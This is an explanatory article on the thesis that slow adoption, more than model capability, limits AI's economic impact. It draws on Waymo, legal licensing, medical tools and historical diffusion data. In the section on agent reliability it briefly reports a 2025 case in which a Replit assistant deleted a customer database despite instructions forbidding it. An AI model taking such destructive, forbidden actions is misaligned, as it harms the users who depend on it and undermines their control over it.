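# The argument that slow adoption, not capability, limits AI's impact

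## What the argument claims

"AI as normal technology" is the thesis that artificial intelligence will transform economies and societies over decades, at the pace at which people and organisations can adopt it and laws can adapt, however fast AI systems improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They offer the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

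Narayanan and Kapoor wrote against the view that AI will soon become a superintelligence, an autonomous system far more capable than any human, which could transform the world or seize it soon after being built. The most widely discussed recent version of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published two weeks before the essay. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) sets out and disputes the usual reasoning, which is that each generation of models is better than the last at building its successor, so general superintelligence follows shortly after AI takes over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they deny that this will automatically or quickly lead to economic transformation or a loss of human control.

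### From a model to a changed profession

The argument needs to distinguish several things that are often lumped together as "AI progress". In *The New "Normal"*, a review of the two authors' work for the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm (2026) gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that runs on it, and the law firms that adopt the tool.

Capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, a result that doesn't depend on whether lawyers use the model. Invention is the development of new AI methods and models, which raises capability. Innovation is the use of those methods to build products and applications, such as a legal research tool.

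Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use the technology. An associate who starts using the tool for her case-law searches has adopted it. Diffusion is the social process by which adoption spreads and deepens, and for a disruptive technology it includes changes to organisations, norms and laws. In the legal example, diffusion would be far along once firms had changed whom they hire and how they bill, and the profession had settled who is responsible for the tool's mistakes.

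Deployment, which is often confused with diffusion, means making a system available for use. A developer can do that for millions of people in a day, but that alone is not diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Integration, which is often confused with adoption, is the degree to which institutions rely on AI for real work and give it access and authority. Suppose two firms pay for the same research tool. At one, associates redo every search by hand, while the other gives the tool access to its client files and sends out the resulting memos after a partner's quick look. A survey would count both firms as adopters, but the second has integrated the tool much further.

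In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption and adaptation and gave each stage its own kind of evidence. Applied to the legal example, his scheme looks like this:

| Stage | In the legal example | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A laboratory trains a better language model | Benchmarks (standardised tests of models) |
| Innovation | A company builds a research tool on the model | Uplift studies (do professionals work better with the product?) |
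| Early adoption | Individual lawyers start to use the tool | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Firms, courts and professional rules change around it | Economic indicators |

Much of the disagreement about how fast AI is moving comes from using a number from one row as evidence about another. A bar exam score is evidence about the first row. It doesn't show whether the tool helps a lawyer prepare a case, and it shows almost nothing about what clients will pay in five years.

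### The premises

Narayanan and Kapoor present the essay as the statement of a worldview, without a point-by-point defence, and they describe its predictions as what they take to be the median outcome. They attach no probabilities. Their case about speed can nonetheless be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has an impact on the world only when people use it.
2. Use spreads at the pace at which people and institutions change.
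3. That pace is slow, and mostly independent of how capable the AI is.
4. Therefore the transformative impact of AI will take decades.

The argument needs its first premise to mean that AI's large effects require wide and deep use. If the premise means only that a model nobody runs does nothing, it is trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment, which leaves room for exceptions, and they have since named one. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their argument from slow diffusion is therefore about the economy and the labour market. For misuse, they rely on a separate argument about whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more and how well society can absorb the damage.

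For the second premise, the essay starts from the observation that even when a new product is free and online from the first day, people need time to rearrange their work around it and learn where it goes wrong. Organisations need longer. Narayanan and Kapoor call anything that caps the pace of one stage between invention and diffusion a "speed limit", and they find such limits at every stage, from the tacit knowledge inside a company to the regulation of medical devices. They add that innovation and diffusion form a feedback loop. Developers learn what a product must do by watching people use it, so slow adoption also slows the product's improvement. The makers of the legal tool therefore cannot perfect it in the laboratory before releasing it to lawyers.

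The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which contains two claims. The first is that earlier general-purpose technologies, those that most of the economy uses and that need many complementary changes, took decades to spread. Factories, for example, were slow to gain from electric power. The second is that a better model does not shorten the process much. If the developer of the legal tool switched to a model that reasons twice as well, the firms would still have to decide who reviews its work and how to charge for it, and the state would still have to decide whether software that advises clients is practising law without a licence. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, report that better models have not yet led to more reliable legal products, because adapting workflows and teaching users takes time.

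But the claim is weaker for a model that could itself redesign the firm's procedures, train its staff, and draft the new professional rules. If such a model shortens the process of adapting, the first two premises can both be true and the conclusion false, because use would still be necessary but would come sooner.

### Why new models do not settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", which separates them from sceptics who expect the technology to stall. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in the essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their forecast had never depended on capabilities stalling. In the September guide, they told readers that neither a poor release nor a breakthrough the next day should change whether anyone accepts their view. *At a glance*,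 an index of their essays, also says that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

No model release can refute the argument, but evidence about the lower rows of the table can count against it. Fast adoption in consequential tasks would be such evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor name the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric to track. They also grant that very capable agents would challenge their claims more than present ones do. They hold that crossing capability thresholds is necessary for transformative effects but not always sufficient, so the role of non-technical barriers can be properly tested only once AI systems have crossed those thresholds.

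The guide briefly restates the thesis. A long causal chain runs from a gain in capability to an effect on society, and benefits and risks arise only when someone deploys AI. Individuals, organisations and governments therefore have many points at which they can shape the outcome, and can worry less about the speed of development. Many of the limits on what AI systems can do are, and should be, outside the systems, so that no AI could remove them by improving its own design.

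In the restatement, the authors call their claim a very weak one, almost tautological to anyone who shares their picture of cause and effect. That may be so, but a long causal chain can still unfold quickly, so the figure of decades has to come from the third premise and the historical record behind it. The phrase "and should be" also affects the argument's strength, because only some of the speed limits are facts about how people learn. Others are choices, such as licensing rules or a refusal to let companies experiment freely on the public, and a government or a company under enough competitive pressure could choose differently. To that extent, the prediction of slowness assumes that societies will follow the authors' advice.

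### Limits the authors set themselves

The essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This caveat is easy to miss in a passage on arms races. The exclusion is large because an army can order its units to use a system, and some of the fears about a sudden shift in power concern armies.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are mistaken, they will more likely be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong. They see their position and that of *AI 2027* as two coherent worldviews, each with its own account of how technology affects society, and doubt that a mixture of the two would be coherent. They add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement. In the restatement, however, the thesis holds even "in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement".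 The footnote is compatible with this, since one can think a claim true in some circumstance and still be less sure of it there, but it weakens the essay's claim that the thesis does not depend on progress in methods.

According to the guide, both the economic case and the safety case also rest on the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. Someone who rejects that premise can still agree that law firms will be slow to reorganise around a research tool, but has much less reason to expect the same pace for a system more capable than every lawyer, manager and legislator involved.

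### Slow is not the same as small

The premises support a limit only on how quickly AI has an impact, not on how large that impact eventually is. If the legal profession needs forty years to reorganise around AI, it may look much the same afterwards as it does now, or it may hardly exist.

Let *K* be the full effect that AI would have once it had spread everywhere, and *s*(*t*) the share of that effect that has arrived by year *t*, so that the impact by then is *K* × *s*(*t*). Slow diffusion means that *s* rises slowly, but it does not limit *K*. If *K* were a doubling of economic output, the first tenth of that effect would add 10% to output, more than many technologies add over their whole history. Even the early years of a slow transition could therefore be turbulent if *K* is large enough.

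The authors do not dispute this. They place their expectations about labour at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the question. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) likewise reads them as putting AI in the same class as electricity, the car and the internet, not as dismissing its importance.

Where they do argue that an effect will be small, they use premises other than slow adoption. Curl and colleagues distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as motions and briefs, from the outcomes that clients want, such as a settled dispute. Success in a lawsuit depends on being better than the other side. If both sides draft ten times as many motions at a tenth of the price each, neither gains an advantage and the total bill stays the same. This limit on the size of the effect applies to contests of this kind, and it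 would remain even if every firm in the country had fully adopted AI.

### What slow integration leaves open

Writers on superintelligence use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to dominate all others. President Trump expressed a similar idea in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, which Sinha (2026) quotes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*: "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, building the most capable system is only one stage, and several more must follow before it has its full impact.

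That process could unfold in two ways. In the first, capability grows faster than integration. Developers would then hold systems far beyond anything that courts, companies or ministries had learnt to handle, and the institutions that had to respond in an emergency would have had almost no practice. In the second, systems gain power only as they are integrated. A system can do little with its capability until people give it files, money or authority, and they would have to do so step by step, with others watching. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the second. Their premises about speed do not establish it, because those premises concern how fast use spreads and do not address what a very capable system, or the few people in control of one, could do in the meantime.

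## What slows the path from a capable model to everyday use

Each of Narayanan's four stages (invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation) builds on the one before. Some obstacles along the way are shortcomings of AI systems, while others come from how people learn, how organisations store what they know, and what the law allows.

### Better methods

At the invention stage, researchers use ideas, data and computing power to produce a method or model that can do more than earlier ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this progress as a "ladder of generality". With each rung, programmers need less effort to make a computer perform a new task, and the same effort covers more tasks. In conventional software, someone has to work out the logic of every task, while a machine learning system derives it from training examples. With a large language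 model, the user can often describe the task in a sentence instead of collecting examples.

Neural networks developed slowly because they had to wait for suitable hardware and because, for decades, most AI researchers neglected them in favour of more fashionable ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that researchers still herd around popular ideas. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI is such a field, and its output of papers doubles in under two years. This part of the case is speculative, since researchers may make a lot of progress by refining an established idea, but the argument from slow adoption does not depend on it.

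### From a model to a dependable product

Product developers turn a model into something that does a particular job for a customer. If each rung of the ladder reduces this work, a high enough rung might eliminate it, because a sufficiently general model could do any job without further development. This has nearly happened for some jobs. For example, a developer can now build a translation app on a language model with little effort.

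According to what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the lesson for methods but deny that it extends to most products. Social media companies, for example, use very general models to recommend posts, yet the rest of such a system, including the business rules and the interface, can run to about a million lines of hand-written code. This example may become outdated, since AI coding assistants can write such code, though someone still has to decide what the business rules should be.

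Some of the knowledge an AI product needs has never been written down. Experienced staff know, for example, which client insists on a phone call and which form the tax office always sends back. Developers can only learn this tacit knowledge by working with each industry, and sometimes with each organisation. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much of it they can reuse for other customers.

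The obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied most closely is the gap between capability and reliability. An AI agent, a system that pursues a task through a series of actions, may be able to do the task and still not do it every time. Small failure rates add up over long tasks. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets one step right and *n* the number of steps. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, that gives:

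| Reliability per step | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% |

Checking and retrying can change these figures a lot. Suppose a checker examines every step of the 99% agent, catches nine errors in ten and never objects to a correct step, and the agent gets one more try when the checker catches an error. Uncaught errors then affect 0.1% of steps and failed second tries another 0.009%, so each step is about 99.89% reliable. The task succeeds about 90% of the time, almost as often as it would if the agent had no checker but made a tenth as many errors.

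This works only if someone or something can recognise the error and the agent can undo it. Programmers can test code and throw it away. An agent that deletes a customer database, as an assistant from the software company Replit did in 2025 despite instructions forbidding it, may be unable to restore it. Retrying also achieves little if the agent misunderstood the task and so repeats the same mistake. But the formula can underestimate success, because it assumes that errors are independent. If an agent's errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, it will complete more of its other tasks without error than the formula predicts.

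In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general office-assistant tasks and a simulation of airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. Over those 24 months, reliability improved moderately in the customer service simulation and barely at all in the assistant tasks, while accuracy rose much faster. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. On the assistant tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, which an agent needs to do to retry at the right times.

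The study covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. It isn't an independent check on the thesis, because Narayanan is also one of its authors, though the team chose its measures before running the experiments. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working unsupervised on high-stakes tasks must be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before unpredictable errors stop being a problem. On a 100-step task without correction, even 99.9% overall requires 99.999% reliability per step. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. They concede that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe progress will follow that line, but two years of data are too few to rule out much faster progress than they expect.

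Human review can make unreliable AI useful. As Rabanser and colleagues note, AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers approve the output before it takes effect. Unreliability is therefore a much greater barrier to replacing people than to assisting them. However, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person must approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the reviewer either starts approving everything without checking or loses out to a less careful competitor. But they argue that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That may be true where the firm bears the losses from its own mistakes, but where customers or bystanders bear them, competition could remove human review and speed up adoption.

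### What benchmark scores leave out

Benchmarks usually report an average from a single run, so they cannot show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what its designers want it to measure. The American bar exam, for example, mostly rewards retrieving and applying memorised law, which is what language models do best.

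They argue that this mismatch is systematic. A benchmark needs tasks with answers that a computer can grade, such as sorting legal requests by area of law. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but filings are hard to grade because competent lawyers disagree about strategy. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the parts of a job that matter least to its future. Forecasters have a similar problem because they need questions with clear outcomes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but that is weak evidence of whether AI will replace mathematicians or engineers.

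Narayanan and Kapoor say that one has to build a product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions to find out whether it is useful. In April 2025 they summarised such uplift studies as showing modest benefits in many occupations, with AI mostly helping workers and seldom replacing them. Copywriters and translators were among the exceptions.

People who make this critique sometimes conclude more from it than it supports. If exam scores are poor evidence of usefulness, a model could also be more useful than its scores suggest, perhaps because people find uses that nobody thought to test. The critique removes one reason to expect sudden economic effects, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect slow ones.

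### Learning where mistakes are costly

How quickly developers can learn from a product's use depends largely on how much harm a mistake could do. Faster learning speeds up the feedback loop between innovation and diffusion.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learnt within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. It needed little more than the rules and a lot of computing power. Losing a game did no harm, and the simulated board was the same as the real one, so the program could play as many games as its hardware allowed.

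Developers of self-driving cars followed a similar loop. Better software allowed the cars to drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which developers used to improve the software. The process took more than two decades. Nobody could simulate traffic as completely as a chessboard, and since errors could kill people, each round of driving could be only somewhat larger than the last.

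Rare but serious failures slow the loop so much because it takes a long time to show that they are rare enough. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in *N* hours, an engineer has to observe about 3*N* hours without one. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Confirming that rate would take about three billion hours without such an error, or about 800 years for a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day. Testing alone cannot provide that assurance, so engineers in such fields also have to analyse in advance how a system could fail, which they can do only if they understand how it works.

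Self-driving car companies that tried to hurry deployment did badly. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety was a major reason for Waymo's lead.

Waymo has since grown from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week by 2026, as UA.News reported in *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It now operates in 15 markets. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, although Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Tesla, Zoox and Motional are also expanding.

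On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic the next day. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside California, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

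Waymo had already halted freeway rides in May over construction zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and resumed the service later in the year. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The department still banned them from California freeways because they kept failing in one recognisable situation and earlier fixes had not worked.

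Self-driving cars therefore support only part of the argument. Developers needed about twenty years to make the cars reliable enough for regulators to allow them on city streets, and rare situations still restrict where they may go. But once Waymo's cars were that reliable, its ridership grew tenfold in about two years, even though errors can be fatal. Truck developers hope for similar growth. Aurora plans to have 30,000 driverless trucks on American highways by 2030, as Land Line reported in *California to Waymo* (2026), though it was still planning to add its next 200 when it announced this.

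### Learning to use it

In early adoption, individuals have a working product but still need to develop the habits that make it worth using. They have to learn which tasks to hand over, how to phrase them, and where errors tend to occur.

People had more time to learn earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s many people put off buying a computer for a few years because of the price, and meanwhile got some practice using the internet at work or at a friend's house. When they bought one, the connection was slow and there were few websites, so their skill grew along with their use. A new AI capability, by contrast, can reach every user on the same day. People constantly have to decide whether to use it for a given task, and mostly they decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant availability has probably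 made diffusion slightly faster, but they think its main effect is to make diffusion feel faster.

Developers have begun to help customers use their models. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor manufacturer John Deere, where they also work directly with farmers on personalised advice about applying pesticides. Customers learn to use the product faster this way, and the developer finds out what the product lacks. But this help requires skilled people on site, so a company cannot extend it to millions of customers as easily as it can release a model.

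Individual skill with AI does not automatically change how an organisation works. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 AI specialists and technology managers at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations, held between March and May 2025. The organisations used AI for writing and data analysis, but in work central to their missions they confined it to closely supervised pilots. The interviewees blamed scattered data, a lack of in-house expertise, inertia and dependence on vendors. They also cited ethical objections, and in some cases their organisations had considered an application and rejected it. The sample is small, and 11 of the 15 interviewees worked on the environment, but it shows that low use can have different causes. Better software might help an organisation that lacks expertise, but it would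 not change the decision of one that refuses to hand over data about refugees.

Large companies face some of the same problems. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) lists the usual obstacles as data, access rights, security, governance, staff training and cost. It is a conceptual paper by an employee of an IT services company, and most of its figures are illustrative. Access rights are easy to overlook, but a company can't safely switch on an assistant that can search all its files until the assistant limits each employee's results to files that employee may see.

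### Rules, liability and reforms that need agreement

Adaptation is the stage in which people who already use a technology rebuild organisations, laws and professional norms around it. Factory owners did this when they redesigned their buildings for electric power. Much of the adaptation AI requires is beyond the control of any single firm.

Medicine has several such constraints. A doctor who relies on a wrong recommendation may face a malpractice suit, and professional codes hold her responsible for the decision. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. In the European Union, the AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Procurement rules may also require a public hospital to specify a system, invite bids and approve a supplier before anyone can use it. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome most of these guardrails, although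 they think critics have a point about "runaway bureaucracy".

Some reforms require many parties to move together. In the guide, the two authors give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the cost of failing to modernise has become enormous. Better equipment alone would not be enough, because controllers, airlines, airports and neighbouring control centres all have to work with the same system. None of them can modernise alone, and the old system has to keep running throughout the change. The authors distinguish such cases from users' habits, which change slowly but fairly predictably. Institutional reform is much less certain. It may take five years or fifty, or it may never happen.

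Institutions sometimes restrict a technology only after it is in wide use. Financial firms automated much of their trading before regulators had adapted, and automated high-frequency trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. Regulators then introduced new curbs, including automatic halts to trading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that societies can regulate a consequential new use when it appears. It is equally evidence that adoption in a high-stakes field can be fast if no rule prevents it and firms expect to profit.

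### Evidence from medicine and law

Much of the essay's case about high-stakes uses rests on older prediction systems. In an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors compiled about 50 applications of machine learning that predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, so that an institution can make a decision about them. Examples include predicting the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a child will be maltreated. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. The researchers rarely found more complex methods and found no transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

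Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation, and they regard safety as a major reason. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates their concern. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, designed it to warn doctors early. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

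The cause was a leak in the training data. One variable recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis. In old records, that prescription is a strong sign that the patient had sepsis, because a doctor had already suspected it. But an early warning has to come before the doctor suspects sepsis, so in practice the tool lacked one of its best clues. Someone would probably have noticed this mistake in a regression with six variables, but it is hard to spot in a complex model with hundreds.

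Both examples can also be read as evidence against the argument. Epic's tool reached hospitals despite its flaw, so the safety limit did not stop it in time. The 50 applications had also spread widely, and courts, insurers and welfare agencies readily adopted automated prediction, even if not the latest methods. They may have had little reason to use newer ones, if complex models predict people's futures hardly better than simple ones.

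More recent evidence from medicine is thin but supports the same conclusion. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan notes that forecasters instead expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a capability in which radiologists still beat AI. In American Medical Association surveys that he and Kapoor cite in the guide, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. Many more used AI for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Both surveys predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so they show that doctors were cautious at the time but are weak evidence of how doctors would treat a much better system.

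In law, one barrier that Curl and colleagues describe is licensing. American states prohibit people without a licence from applying legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances, and in some states doing so is a serious crime. In New York, the non-profit organisation Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in a form for responding to debt collection lawsuits. More than 70% of defendants in such cases lose because they never respond. Upsolve sued for protection against the state's rules on unauthorised practice and won, but an appeals court overturned the decision. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits under similar rules since 2011, most recently in 2024. It is still unclear whether an AI tool that gives legal advice breaks these rules, and that uncertainty is a risk for anyone who wants to offer one.

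The pattern holds in law, at least for services offered directly to the public. It is weaker for work that requires no legal judgement. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work and much of the rest on finding clients, administration and collecting payment. A small firm can use AI for those tasks without permission from a court or bar association. The report also relies on cases and older data, so it explains why adoption might be slow without measuring how slow it is. Two of its authors are Kapoor and Narayanan themselves.

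Some legal barriers would also be easier to remove than others. A state legislature could vote to rewrite the rules on unauthorised practice, or to let companies that lawyers don't own sell legal services. It would be harder to speed up judges, because the system exists to provide their judgement. If AI lets lawyers file far more motions, Curl and colleagues expect judges either to take longer over their decisions or to delegate more of them to assistants.

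## How long earlier technologies took to spread, and why

Obstacles such as licensing and liability can explain why adoption is slow, but they don't show how many years it will take. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes the electrification of factories in the most detail.

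### Electric motors in American factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David drew attention to this case to help explain why productivity in the industrialised West was growing disappointingly slowly while microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology were advancing quickly. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that the dynamo, which generates electric current, had gone through a similar phase.

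Light bulbs were available by 1879, and Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's retelling of David's paper. Steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery then, according to Devine (1983). Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and in 1929, 45 years after the first use of an electric motor in a factory, electric motors provided about 78% of that capacity. The large gains in productivity came nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened.

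A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned a system of shafts and belts that drove all the machines at the same speed. Because every machine had to connect to this system, owners stacked the factory's floors around the engine and arranged the machines first by access to power and only then by the order of the work.

Some factory owners electrified by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained almost nothing measurable, according to Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a blog post about David's argument. The shafts, belts and floors stayed in place, so materials took the same awkward route through the building. Owners gained far more from "unit drive", in which each machine has its own small motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange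 the machines in the order of the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that firms also needed new ways to organise work and control production, which they could find only by experimenting in each industry. Workers gained autonomy, so firms had to change whom they hired and how they trained them. Owners whose old factories were still sound had a further reason to wait, because most of the benefit required a new building.

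The 40 years therefore include both the long time factories took to buy motors and the time they then took to reorganise around them. Weak productivity growth before 1900 is unsurprising if most factories still ran on steam. A firm can start using a chatbot without buying machinery or waiting for a power station. If AI requires only the reorganisation, 40 years may be too long an estimate, but it may be too short if hospitals and courts are harder to reorganise than factories.

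David did not treat the delay as a constant. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, he stresses that such transitions are contingent and path-dependent, meaning that their course depends on accidents and earlier choices.

### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The study covered 166 countries over two centuries and 15 technologies, including railways, telephones, electricity, cars, personal computers and MRI scanners.

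For most of these technologies, nobody recorded the first use in each country. Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred the date from how use grew later, such as the growth in tonnage of a country's steam and motor ships. In their model, productivity with a new technology rises quickly at first, because each additional version adds a lot to the few already in use, and then more steadily. The straighter a country's usage curve has become, the longer ago it probably adopted the technology. They used American data to estimate the features that each technology's curve shares across countries, allowed for differences in income, and looked for the adoption date that best fitted the data from each of the other countries.

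The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788. Comin and Hobijn's model estimates that steam and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. In their 2008 draft, only 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology gave plausible and precise results. In most of the other cases, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented.

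The draft puts the average lag slightly higher, at 47 years, but lags varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one technology. The median was 35 years and the standard deviation 39. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for 18%.

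Newer technologies also spread faster. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average lag before countries adopted it was 4.3 years shorter. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so the digital age alone can't explain it. Comin and Hobijn point out that the trend cannot continue forever, but it is evidence against a fixed lag of decades.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, with a wide range:

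| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Some of this acceleration is an artifact of the data. A technology invented in 2009 cannot have a lag of 50 years in data that end in 2023, and technologies that have hardly spread are left out of the dataset. All the technologies invented after 1990 are generations of mobile network. For these, the data measure deployment by counting everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people who don't own a phone. The paper's headline figures, a fall from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000, are also hard to reconcile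 with its table, in which the only two technologies from after 2000 have average lags of 7 and 2 years.

These lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, not how much people use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) separated the two for 25 technologies. With the same approach, Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use a technology a little over half as intensively as advanced ones, and cars about a quarter as intensively. Among technologies invented before 1990, the newer ones arrived sooner but left a wider gap in intensity. The same data that show faster arrival therefore also support Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between availability and use.

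There is also evidence that technologies came to spread faster within a single rich country. WIPO's chapter *How do new technologies diffuse?* describes a study of 31 electrical household goods introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from a few households to nearly all of them. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved. Higher incomes and existing infrastructure, such as broadcast networks, helped. This is better evidence than the country data of how quickly people start using a technology, but a family doesn't have to reorganise to use a household product such as a microwave oven.

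According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, solar panels took more than half a century to reach a significant market share, and a cleaner method of making iron took six decades to reach 1%. By contrast, genetically modified cotton covered 80% of cotton land in the United States within about ten years and in South Africa within five, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approval process. Farmers can also plant new seed in the same fields with much of the same equipment. But genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to approval. As with Waymo's cars, development and regulation took much longer than the growth that followed.

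### The shape of the curve

The spread of a technology often looks like a stretched letter S when plotted over time. The economist Zvi Griliches found this shape in 1957 in the spread of hybrid corn among farmers in the American Midwest. A few farmers tried the seed, others waited to see how they fared, and then most switched within a short period. The usual formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

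*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

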